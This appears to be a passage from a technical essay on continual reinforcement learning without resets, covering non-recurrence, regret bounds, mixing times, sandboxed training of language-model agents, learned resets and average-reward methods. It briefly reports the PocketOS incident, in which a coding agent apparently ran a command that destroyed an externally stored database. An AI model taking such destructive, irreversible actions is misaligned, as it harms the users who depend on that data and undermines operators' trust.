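Strictly speaking, nothing outside a simulator ever returns to an earlier state. PocketOS got its data back, but by then its customers had gone 30 hours without service and its founder had learned to distrust a tool.

A central objection to the usual theory in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) is that ergodicity assumptions are unrealistic for real-world settings. The paper grants that they suit some problems. In a grid world an agent can walk back to any square, and in Go it can start a new game and replay the same moves to reach the same position. An agent in the real world can't go back to an earlier state in either way. The paper uses its own reader as an example: "You, the reader, can never revisit the state before you read these words." It concludes that an agent in such settings can't even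 estimate its expected return.

A *history process* models the environment without these assumptions. A history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, and the environment is a function that takes a history and a next action and gives the probability of each next observation. The definition doesn't require any situation to recur. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, that an agent can never feed an old history back into the environment, because every new step makes the history longer.

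If we treat each history as a state, the agent visits each state at most once, so every state is transient under every policy. There is no recurrent class, which is possible only because there are infinitely many histories. The diameter is also infinite, because for any two different histories, at least one can't be reached from the other.

But this argument would rule out learning in environments where it is possible. The history of a robot that circles through three rooms also grows at every step and never repeats, yet UCRL2 can learn to act well there because the rooms recur and only the current room matters for what happens next. Non-recurrence is a problem only if the agent has no small set of facts to track that recurs and determines what happens next.

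The *big world hypothesis* is a reason to think that real agents often lack such a set. Khurram Javed presented it in a 2023 seminar and published a paper on it with Richard Sutton in 2024. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's notice of the seminar (Amii, 2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the optimal policy or the value of every state.

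Even a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can take $2^{10{,}000}$ forms, or about $10^{3010}$. Even if only a tiny fraction of these ever occur, no agent can store a separate estimate for each, so it must treat many different situations as the same. Partial observation has a similar effect. *RL in Big Worlds* (Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2026), the announcement of a workshop that Javed and Sutton helped to organise, describes an agent that sees only a small portion of the world's full state.

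Lumping situations together can make a stable world look unstable. Suppose a robot slips on 1 in 100 trips down a corridor when the floor is dry and 1 in 5 when it is wet, but cannot sense rain. To the robot, the corridor's slipperiness drifts up and down for no apparent reason, although the laws that govern rain and floors haven't changed. Elelimy and colleagues conclude more generally that a world much richer than the agent will appear unpredictably non-stationary even if it is stationary.

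*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that larger computers won't solve the problem, because an agent is part of the world it acts in and so remains limited relative to that world, whatever its capacity.

Partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), the standard model in which an agent sees only clues about a hidden state, don't settle the matter either. In an earlier version of *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) remark that the trouble lies in the assumptions that usually come with such models. They do say that the dependence on the starting state would disappear if the agent could reliably reverse its actions, and so reach the best performance whatever it had done before. This concession is important because such an agent could recover its prospects of performing well even if the world never returned to an earlier state.

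### When the agent's summary repeats but the world does not

The main reply to the argument from non-recurrence is that an agent stores and uses only a summary of its history, the *agent state*, and learning requires only that this summary repeats. For example, a reader can't go back to the moment before this paragraph, but has started many paragraphs in a similar condition, and what happened then is evidence about what will happen with the next one.

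In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) turn this reply into an algorithm with a regret bound. They do not assume that the environment is an MDP or ever restarts, that an agent can assess the optimal policy in a manageable time, or that the agent knows how long it will operate. The designer supplies a rule that computes the next agent state from the current one, the action and the new observation.

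The algorithm is a form of *Q-learning*. For each agent state $s$ and action $a$, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that will follow, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it does three things:

1. It adds one to $N(s,a)$, the number of times it has taken $a$ in $s$.
2. It moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next agent state.
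3. It adds a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, so that rarely tried actions look attractive.

The discount factor also rises over time, so the agent looks further ahead. After $t$ steps its planning horizon is about $t^{1/5}$ steps, which is 16 after a million steps and 100 after ten billion.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with a service station that handles one customer at a time. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs \$0.50, while slow service is free but has only a 1 in 2 chance of finishing at each step. If each of the last twelve customers was served in a single step, a new customer is certain to arrive as soon as there is room. Otherwise, the chance of an arrival is only about 0.1 per step. The agent state records only whether a customer is present, so the agent can't see the station's reputation.

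Under these rules, an agent that always gives slow service earns about \$0.09 per step, and one that always gives fast service eventually earns \$0.50. But an agent that switches from slow to fast earns only about \$0.05 per step until twelve customers in a row have had fast service, which takes around 110 steps. Two simpler agents that Dong and colleagues used for comparison never left slow service. Their own agent could not observe the twelve-customer record that drives later arrivals, but it still learned that its choices affect them, and its average earnings over 200 simulations rose.

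The theorem compares the agent with any policy $\pi$. With $S$ now standing for the number of agent states, $A$ for the number of actions and $\lambda_\pi$ for the gain of $\pi$ from the start, the regret $\sum_t (\lambda_\pi - r_t)$ is in expectation at most

$$\Big(120\sqrt{SA\log(2T^2)} + 5\tau_\pi\Big)T^{4/5} + 3\Delta T + \big(54SA + 18\log T\big)T^{1/5} + 2\tau_\pi^5$$

The number of states in the environment does not appear, and neither does its mixing time. Two other quantities replace them.

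The *distortion* $\Delta$ measures how much the agent's summary leaves out. Histories that lead to the same agent state can differ in the best discounted total reward achievable after a given next action. $\Delta$ is the largest such difference over all agent states, actions and sufficiently long planning horizons. Because the term $3\Delta T$ is proportional to $T$, the guarantee allows a loss of $3\Delta$ at every step forever.

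The *averaging time* $\tau_\pi$ measures how long it takes to assess $\pi$. Write $\lambda_\pi(h,T)$ for the expected average reward over $T$ steps when the agent follows $\pi$ after history $h$. Then $\tau_\pi$ is the smallest number for which

$$\big|\lambda_\pi(h,T) - \lambda_\pi\big| \le \frac{\tau_\pi}{T} \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ and every } T$$

In principle, this answers the argument from non-recurrence. Even if the exact state of the world never returns, the agent can still learn if its summary returns and leaves out little that matters. But the summary can leave out very little. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative unless $\Delta$ is below 1/3. All histories that share an agent state must then lead to nearly the same *total* future reward, to within a third of what the agent can earn in one step. A finer summary lowers $\Delta$ but increases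 $S$, and in a big world a fine enough summary may have more states than the agent can handle.

Even the service station fails this condition. When a customer is present, a station with a good reputation can expect to earn about \$50 more in total than one that has just kept a customer waiting, yet the agent state is the same in both cases. The theorem therefore allows a loss of around \$150 per step at a station that never takes in more than \$1 per step. Rescaling the rewards to the required range doesn't help. The agent's success there is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it. That success also depended on adjusted learning schedules, and improvement took a very long time with the schedules the theorem covers. Dong and colleagues call bounds of this kind very weak and value them mainly for qualitative insight.

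The reply fails when mistakes are irreversible. At the service station the agent can always recover, because twelve quick services fully restore its reputation, but at the fork it can't undo taking the exit to B. Let $\pi$ be the policy of taking the exit to A, with a gain of 1 from the start, and let $h$ be a history that has already led into B. From there $\pi$ earns 0.2 per step however long it runs, so the definition requires $0.8 \le \tau_\pi/T$ for every $T$. No finite $\tau_\pi$ satisfies this, so the averaging time is infinite. The same is true of every other policy, because none can earn as much in B as in A. A better summary doesn't help, since the agent may already remember which exit it took. The inequality behind the abstract's promise of "some level of competence in any environment" does hold at the fork, but only because its right-hand side is infinite.

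A better definition could not fix this. Before it chooses, an agent with no prior information can't tell this fork from one in which the rewards of A and B are swapped. So in at least one of the two forks, it enters the poorer region with probability at least one half, and its expected loss in that fork is at least 0.4 per step from then on.

### Slowness

Even in forgiving environments, an agent may not run long enough to benefit. Ignoring constants, the bound of Dong and colleagues becomes informative only after about $\tau_\pi^5$ steps, where $\tau_\pi$ is the comparison policy's averaging time. If $\tau_\pi$ is 100, that is ten billion steps, or 317 years at one step a second.

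*Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2022) studies how such waiting times grow with the size of a problem. It considers families of increasingly large MDPs in which some region, such as one task among many, has an interior that the optimal policy keeps visiting as the region grows. The paper proves that mixing times in any such family grow at least as fast as some power of the number of states. This is because an agent with good long-run behaviour spends longer in a larger region before it moves to the next, and its recent experience reflects where it started until it has moved around many times. The power may be small, so we can't tell from the theorem alone how long an agent has to wait.

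They joined seven Atari games into one endless environment that switches between games at random after a fixed number of steps, and built a similar sequence from five simulated robots. They ran publicly available policies that already performed well, rather than training agents on these environments, and measured how many steps passed before a policy's average reward settled to within a given percentage of its long-run value. This *return mixing time* rose roughly in proportion to both the number of games, which they varied from two to six, and the time between switches, which they varied from 1,000 to 30,000 steps.

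Many experiments on continual learning use six Atari games with 50 million steps on each. Riemer and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that measuring the average reward there to within 10% takes about 5 billion steps, and to within 5% about 15 billion. At one step a second, 15 billion steps would take 475 years, and that is only to evaluate one fixed policy. The estimate is rough, because 50 million steps is more than 1,600 times the longest interval they tested. The experimenters also chose the switching schedule themselves. Whatever the exact figure, an agent can't know how well it does across six games until it has seen each of them several times.

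In practice, agents update their policies sooner than that. An agent learns from whatever task it currently faces, so its behaviour drifts towards that task at the expense of the others. Riemer and colleagues connect this with *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They trained agents for 10,000 steps in a small grid world with up to 1,000 possible goals. When there were many goals and each stayed in place for a long time, the agents did little better than moving at random.

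Riemer and colleagues assume that every policy has a single recurrent class, which excludes permanent choices between good and bad regions. They justify this by noting that any problem can be made to fit by adding a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ to every transition, and they say that this changes each policy's gain by an amount of order $\varepsilon$. At the fork, the gain changes much more. If A and B have three states each, then however small $\varepsilon$ is, the agent moves between the regions in the long run. The gain of the policy that heads for A falls from 1 to about 0.66, and the gain of the policy that heads for B rises from 0.2 to about 0.54. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, an agent in B would take about 250 million steps to leave, so the modification makes hardly any difference to an agent that runs for a million steps.

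Later regret bounds that use the bias span $H$ instead of the mixing time have the same problem. If two of the Atari games differ by 0.1 in average reward per step, and the environment picks each next game independently, an agent that starts in the better game gets 0.1 more reward per step, on average, for 50 million steps. The span is therefore at least 5 million. Riemer and colleagues suggest that agents in such environments might do better to keep adapting to their current surroundings than to look for one policy that is best everywhere.

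### Environments that change

That suggestion is also the main thesis of Behdin and colleagues, who argue that deployed systems should never stop learning if they still receive a reward signal and can't represent or find the optimal policy. They reason that the environment changes after deployment, which undermines the learning guarantees even when the agent can return to any state.

UCRL2, for example, averages all its past observations of a state. If a robot crosses a corridor 5,000 times with a slip rate of 0.1, and then another 5,000 times with a rate of 0.5 after the flooring changes, its estimate is 0.3. With 100 states, the margin $\sqrt{S/N}$, without constants and logarithms, is 0.1 after these 10,000 visits. The estimate is off by 0.2 for slipping and 0.2 for not slipping, a total of 0.4, so the agent wrongly rules out the corridor's true probabilities.

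Behdin and colleagues distinguish four sources of change: the agent's own actions, outside causes, new goals, and situations that never came up in training. Change is not a separate failure in addition to irreversibility, non-recurrence and slowness, however. If the description of a state includes whatever has changed, such as the date or the condition of the floor, the transition probabilities are fixed again, and the difficulty reappears as one of the three:

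| Change | Difficulty once the state includes it |
|---|---|
| Demand varies with the season | Slowness, because each season returns only once a year |
| Hardware ages | Non-recurrence, because each degree of wear occurs once, whatever the agent does |
| A recommender system alters its users' tastes | Irreversibility, if the old tastes do not come back and the new ones earn less |
| A rare disaster occurs for the first time | No earlier visit to learn from, and irreversibility if the agent does not survive it |

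When a company gives the agent a new goal by changing what it rewards, the agent's records of reward go out of date, but its records of how the world responds to its actions remain valid.

Behdin and colleagues describe two commercial systems as evidence that continual learning works in practice. Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type, handles over 400 million requests a day. Collecting the data for each update takes one and a half to two hours from the release of the current model. The learning system made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a matching system that learns each time it assigns a driver to a passenger, and it brought in more than \$30 million in additional revenue a year.

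Both systems learn successfully although no two requests or rides are exactly the same, which supports the idea that only the agent's summary has to repeat. But neither system is close to learning from a single life. Cursor Tab learns from an enormous number of users in parallel, and its training objective counts only the immediate reward for each suggestion, so it doesn't need to account for long-run reward. Mistakes also do little harm in either system. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a poor match at Lyft delays a passenger and puts a driver in the wrong part of town until the next ride.

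## What episodes supply and what happens without them

Unlike Cursor Tab, an agent with one body or one server can make many comparable attempts only if something keeps returning it to the start. Resets make it possible to estimate a policy's return, and make every mistake temporary.

### Estimating a return from repeated starts

Suppose an agent at the fork chooses its exit by coin flip, and a script returns it to the start after 101 steps. The first step earns nothing, so the return is 100 if the agent went to A and 20 if it went to B. The expected return is 60. Someone who doesn't know the rewards can find this out by *Monte Carlo evaluation*, which means running $n$ episodes and averaging their returns $G_i$:

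$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the returns}}{\sqrt n}$$

The standard deviation here is 40, so the standard error after 100 episodes is 40/√100 = 4. This calculation holds only if the returns are independent and come from the same distribution. Resets ensure both, because each episode starts from the same distribution of states and nothing carries over from the previous one. As Elelimy and colleagues point out, episodes supply such returns for any fixed policy, and researchers usually evaluate policies this way.

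Comparing policies takes more episodes. A policy that goes to A with probability 0.6 has an expected return of 68, 8 more than the coin flip. With $n$ episodes for each policy, the standard error of the difference is $56/\sqrt n$. Even in an environment as simple as the fork, it takes 196 episodes of each policy to reduce the standard error to 4, half the true difference.

Resets also connect states, as when a small chance of a reset at every step made the fork communicating. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the EARL benchmark in 2021, models occasional resets as a change to the transition probabilities:

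$$\tilde P(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \varepsilon\,\rho(\cdot)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a reset at each step. From any state, the agent returns to a starting state after $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average. From there, for each state it could reach, some policy leads there, so resets make the reachable part of any MDP communicating, even if it contains traps.

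At the fork, taking the wrong exit then loses $0.8/\varepsilon$ on average. The loss is 80 if resets come every 100 steps and 80,000 if they come every 100,000, and it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. According to the EARL paper, episodic experiments usually reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, whereas a person intervening every few hours or days would provide one reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

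### One life at the fork

Without the script, the agent flips its coin only once. Suppose it enters B and stays there for a million steps. It then has a million rewards but only one sample of what follows the flip, which is too few to calculate a standard deviation. Running the agent longer improves the estimate of B's gain, but not the estimate of the start state's gain.

Now take a second fork that is the same except that region A gives 0 per step instead of 1. Once the agent has entered B, the probability of its whole history $h$ is

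$$\Pr(h) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. The product contains only actions the agent took and transitions it went through, and none of them involve A. The two forks therefore produce the same data with the same probability. Any method that estimates A's gain from this history must give the same answer $x$ for both forks, although the true gains are 1 and 0. In at least one of them, $x$ is wrong by 0.5 or more. In statistical terms, A's gain is not *identifiable* from a life spent in B.

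Prior beliefs don't supply the missing evidence. If the agent initially thought that the rewards of the two regions were unrelated, a million steps in B won't change its belief about A. If it thought they were related, it will revise that belief, but the accuracy of the revision depends on how accurate the assumed relation is.

The agent can still learn a lot about B. It can move freely between B's states, so it can try each action many times, estimate the gain and bias of different policies there, and improve. It can also bound the value of the start state. A's gain must lie between 0 and 1 because all rewards do, so the gain of the coin-flip policy from the start lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The true value is 0.6, but more experience in B will not narrow that range.

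Ranking two agents is just as hard. Suppose agent X takes the exit to A with probability 0.9 and agent Y with probability 0.5, and an observer watches one life of each. X does better in 45% of such comparisons and Y in 5%. In the other half, both end up in the same region and earn the same reward. Watching for longer doesn't change these percentages. More generally, Elelimy and colleagues argue that without the communicating assumption, an agent may have a high average reward only because it was lucky with the region it ended up in. This is one reason they propose judging agents by deviation regret, which evaluates an agent only in the situations it actually met.

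*Off-policy* methods, which estimate the value of one policy from data collected by another, might seem to offer a way out. The basic technique, importance sampling, multiplies each result by how much more or less likely the other policy was to produce it. Suppose the agent flips a coin at the fork and wants to know the gain of a policy that takes the exit to A with probability 0.9. Results from A get a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and results from B get $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. Over many lives, half of them in each region, the weighted average is

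$$0.5 \times 1.8 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.92$$

which is correct. But an agent with one life gets an estimate of either 1.8, which is more than any policy can earn, or 0.04. The method is right on average over lives that the agent doesn't have. If the agent had been certain to take the exit to B, even many lives wouldn't have helped, because there would be no results from A to reweight.

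Off-policy methods are useful inside B because the agent keeps returning to the same choices and can use old data to evaluate new policies, but for states outside B it can only extrapolate. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) warn in *You Only Live Once* that a value function learned from earlier data is inaccurate in states outside that data, and that an agent may move towards unfamiliar states whose value it overestimates.

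### Repeated starts in the training of language models

For a language model, going back to the start is cheap because the training program can simply submit the same prompt again. A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), depends on this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. The model makes $N$ separate attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its *advantage* is

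$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Older methods train a second model to predict the expected return. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains that GRPO doesn't need one because it compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt.

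With only one attempt, the reward equals its own mean, so the model has nothing to compare it with and learns nothing from it. The same happens when all attempts succeed or all fail. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the probability of this for a task with success rate $p$ and $G$ attempts as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 100% for one attempt whatever the success rate. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, it is 66% with eight attempts and 44% with sixteen.

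The training system in that paper therefore gives the hardest tasks the most attempts. A task gets sixteen attempts if the model has failed it every time, eight if the results are mixed and five if the model has always solved it. Of 112 tasks that the model had failed in all four trial runs, 70 produced at least one success and one failure in the first round of training with sixteen attempts.

Agents that edit files and install software change their surroundings, so repeating the prompt does not restore the starting state. They train in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments that the training program can copy and restore. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can return a sandbox to an earlier state within milliseconds, or start many copies from the same state.

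This allows training to restart from the middle of an attempt as well as from the beginning. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the sandbox at steps where the model's next action is uncertain, then tries several continuations from each. Comparing continuations that share a beginning removes the variation caused by differences in how attempts began. At the fork, a coin-flipping agent's return varies only with its choice of exit, so comparing attempts that start inside the same region would remove all the variation. Across two language models and three test environments, the method raised success rates by 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points over GRPO for the same amount of computation.

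Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, save the agent's entire disk and its conversation after every turn. When an attempt fails, the model reads the test results, picks an earlier point and continues from there. They trained the model Qwen3.8-27B this way and compared it with standard GRPO on three sets of long programming tasks:

| Percentage of tasks solved | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
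|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| DeepSWE | 37.2 | 33.6 | 40.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4 | 39.3 | 64.0 |

GRPO made the model worse on two of the three. Restoring earlier states may not explain the whole difference, because SPROUT also uses the test results to decide where and how to try again, while GRPO uses only success or failure.

Resetting a sandbox restores only what is inside it. A snapshot of the coding agent's machine would not have brought back PocketOS's database, which was stored with an outside provider. If the only reward in training is for passing the tests, a command that destroys data counts the same as any other failed attempt.

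### Removing the resets

Experiments on simulated robots show that standard algorithms depend heavily on resets even where no mistake is permanent. The EARL paper trained a simulated cheetah and fish with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an algorithm that learns the value of actions while keeping its behaviour partly random. The interval between resets varied from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, and both animals learned much less when resets were rare.

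The cheetah only has to run across an endless plain, and its problem came from the learning algorithm. SAC updates each value estimate from the next one, so errors build up over long stretches. Breaking this chain of updates every 1,000 steps largely solved the problem. It didn't help the fish, which has to swim to a target and then leave before it can practise reaching it again.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested four standard algorithms, SAC, DDPG, TD3 and PPO, on five simulated robots without resets. The study deliberately used weakly communicating environments and left out Hopper, a one-legged robot that cannot get up after a fall. Each algorithm had ten runs of 3 million steps per task. On three of the five tasks, no algorithm learned to perform reasonably well in most runs.

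They then added random resets with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. The table shows how much the resets raised the final reward per step, as a percentage of the algorithm's original advantage over random behaviour.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| Humanoid standing up | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Ant | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |
| Reaching a target | – | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
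| Pushing an object | 2 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The dash marks a case where the algorithm without resets did worse than random behaviour. The figures use whichever of the three reset rates worked best, which slightly favours resets. Even so, resets clearly matter for the first three tasks but hardly at all for the last two, where the target or object moved to a new position every 50 or 100 steps anyway.

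Wan and colleagues found two reasons for the difference. The humanoid got stuck close to the ground. It could have escaped, but the algorithm didn't explore enough to find out how, and resets freed it. The recorded angle of the swimmer's front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the agent kept meeting what looked like new situations although the robot's posture was familiar. When Wan and colleagues recorded the angle so that it repeated after each full turn, SAC improved by 1,027% without any resets. This supports the argument that an agent's summary of the world has to repeat, even if the world's exact state does not.

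Poor exploration also explains the failures in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025). A simulated two-jointed arm had to reach one target after another. With the arm reset every 50 steps, SAC learned the task. Without these resets, it failed or learned far more slowly in most of ten runs, and the arm often sat still or pressed against the limit of its joint. This seems to have happened mainly because SAC gave some actions much higher values than others and then kept choosing them.

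Farrahi and Mahmood tested one remedy that made behaviour more random whenever the average reward over the last 100 steps was no better than over the 100 before. This recovered the lost performance in simulation. It also worked on a real robot arm, where a second remedy that had done well in simulation caused emergency stops. However, they ran each method only once on the arm. In the simulated tasks where the robot could fall or flip over, they still reset it when that happened, so the remedy helps an agent that has stopped exploring but doesn't help one that can't get up.

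The newest results concern robots that start with considerable skill. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, two large models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. The simulated robot had to put objects on plates and other receptacles, and had 80 steps for each task. Both models reached a success rate of 65% with a reset after every task. With a reset after every four tasks, OpenVLA reached 37% and SpatialVLA 25%, and with a reset after every 32 tasks, they reached 0% and 2%.

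Returning only the robot's arm to its usual position between tasks, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success by 25 points with four tasks and 10 with 32. But the objects still spread across the table until some were out of reach, after which every attempt failed. Even this experiment is far from a single life, because each model trained in 64 copies of the environment at once.

Rare resets can also have advantages. Wu and colleagues tested the models on tables with overlapping objects, which didn't occur among the starting positions in training. SpatialVLA succeeded 64% of the time when trained with a reset every four tasks, and 55% when trained with a reset after each one. An agent that has to work in the mess it has made practices in a wider range of situations.

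### Learning to undo

If nobody resets the environment, the agent might learn to do so itself. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. The *forward policy* learns the task, and the *reset policy*, also called the backward policy, learns to return to the start. They take turns:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy estimates how well it could return to the start after that action. If it earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability of getting back.
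3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over early. Otherwise the agent acts, and the forward policy continues until its time is up.
4. The reset policy tries to bring the agent back to the start and learns from the attempt.
5. If it fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the environment.

The estimate in step 2 comes from several neural networks, which gives the agent some indication of how uncertain the estimate is. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced human resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated cheetah on a cliff needed about a tenth as many human resets as with ordinary training and reached a higher final reward.

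A reset policy also makes the agent keep practising. Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to catch a ball in a cup. The agent with only a forward policy kept the ball in the cup after catching it, because that gave the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch reliably. The agent with a reset policy kept tipping the ball out and trying again.

EARL tested this method and two later ones, R3L and VaPRL. R3L replaces the return to the start with a search for unfamiliar states, so that the next attempt begins somewhere new. VaPRL chooses starting points that get harder as the agent improves. In three of the tasks, a robot had to move a mug, close a door or insert a peg. The table shows the final success rate, averaged over five runs.

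| Training method | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward policy only | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and reset policy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Outside reset every 200 to 300 steps | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All but the last method still had an outside reset every 100,000 or 200,000 steps. Learned resets were good enough for the mug and the door but almost useless for the peg. Newer and larger models haven't changed this. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training SpatialVLA to put objects back was no better than leaving them where they were. This was because learning to put them back was as hard as learning the task, and the robot could knock objects out of reach while doing either.

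Learned resets work only if the agent can return to the start. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that some policy can do this from at least one of the best states the agent can reach. The fork violates this assumption because no policy leads back from A. An agent that knew this would give both exits a zero chance of return and refuse both, although one is five times as good as the other. An agent that didn't know couldn't find out safely. As Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and a person has rescued it.

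In Wu and colleagues' study, the most effective method was a program that checked after each task whether an object had fallen off the table or moved out of reach, and reset the scene if so. It raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64%, and remained the best method when every method had the same total number of resets. The check relied on exact positions from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have.

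An appendix to the EARL paper extends its model to environments with permanent mistakes by giving the agent a limited budget for human help. The state now includes the remaining budget $h$, and the agent has extra actions that call for a human. Each call reduces $h$ by $c(s,a)$, which can depend on the situation, and training ends when the budget runs out. If the budget is 10 and each call uses 1, the agent gets nine rescues, because the tenth call ends training. At the fork, one rescue would be enough to try B, come back and try A.

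This puts a price on repeated starts, but it requires a rescuer who can actually undo the damage. A person can put a block back within a robot's reach but can't unbreak a wine glass. (Algorithms that consult a mentor before a risky action try to avoid the need for rescue.)

Resets can also create bad incentives. Farrahi and Mahmood found that when Hopper was reset without penalty after a fall, the agent could get the most reward per step by diving forward, falling and starting again. They had to add a penalty of 500 for each fall. When Wan and colleagues let agents decide when to reset, all four algorithms did considerably worse on the humanoid walking task than with automatic resets.

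### One attempt with prior experience

Learned resets are still meant to produce a policy that can do a task repeatedly. Chen and colleagues consider an agent that has to succeed only once, such as a rescue robot that must fetch an object from a damaged building. They call this problem *single-life reinforcement learning*. The agent has data from a related environment, for instance the same building before the disaster, and then gets one long trial in the new environment, without resets or help. It should complete the task as quickly as possible, so the objective is the return from that one trial rather than the expected return over many.

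Their algorithm, QWALE, encourages the agent to return to familiar states when it strays into unfamiliar ones. A neural network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish states in the earlier data from states in the current life. QWALE trains it with more weight on earlier states that have a high estimated value. The agent receives an extra reward of $-\log(1-q(s))$, where $q(s)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that state $s$ comes from the earlier data. This reward is about 2.3 for $q = 0.9$ and 0.1 for $q = 0.1$, so the agent has an incentive to move towards familiar states that previously led to success.

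Chen and colleagues tested QWALE on four simulated tasks, each with something new in the final trial: a mug in an unfamiliar place, a strong sideways wind, hurdles in a runner's path, and two kitchen tasks that the agent had only seen separately. QWALE succeeded within 200,000 steps in 35 of 40 lives. An agent that continued training with SAC succeeded in 19, and often drifted through unfamiliar states for the rest of its trial.

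Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, so these tasks have no traps. The half-cheetah, for example, can get back on its feet after flipping over. Their comparison of the algorithms also uses ten separate lives per method and task, which requires restarting the simulation. A rescue robot using QWALE would have only one life, so it could not tell whether another algorithm would have done better.

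## Whether average reward solves the problem

An agent with one life can average its reward over many steps, even though it can't average its return over many attempts. Average-reward reinforcement learning maximises this long-run average reward, called the gain, and needs no resets, end point or discount factor. Elelimy and colleagues mention it as the obvious reply to their claim that nobody can estimate an expected return in a world without resets.

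### One equation and one long run

In a weakly communicating MDP, the reply works. The best achievable gain $g^*$ is the same from every state, and it satisfies one equation per state:

$$g^* + h(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big]$$

Here $h(s)$ is a *relative value*. The difference $h(s) - h(s')$ is the extra total reward an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ instead of $s'$ and then acts well. Adding the same constant to every $h(s)$ leaves these differences unchanged. An agent that always takes an action that maximizes the right-hand side achieves the gain $g^*$.

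For the machine that breaks down, the values $g^* = 5/6$, $h(\text{broken}) = 0$ and $h(\text{working}) = 5/3$ solve the optimality equation. When the machine works, gentle use gives $1 + 0.9 \times 5/3 = 2.5$ and hard use gives $1 + 0.75 \times 5/3 = 2.25$. The larger number equals $g^* + h(\text{working}) = 5/6 + 5/3$. When the machine is broken, the right-hand side is $0.5 \times 5/3 = 5/6$, which equals $g^* + h(\text{broken})$. So 5/6 is the best possible gain, and gentle use achieves it.

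A learning agent doesn't know the probabilities in this equation, but it can solve the equation from experience. The standard method is *relative value iteration Q-learning*, or RVI Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced for unichain MDPs. Yu and Heidt build on it. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. When action $a$ in state $s$ brings reward $r$ and leads to $s'$, the agent changes the estimate to

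$$Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r - f(Q) + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ shrinks as updates accumulate. $f(Q)$ is a single number computed from the estimates, such as the estimate for one chosen state and action. Without subtracting $f(Q)$, the estimates would keep growing, because every step adds more reward. When the estimates are too high, $f(Q)$ is too, so subtracting it lowers them, and when they are too low, they rise. They settle only when $f(Q) = g^*$, so the agent can then find the best gain by computing $f(Q)$.

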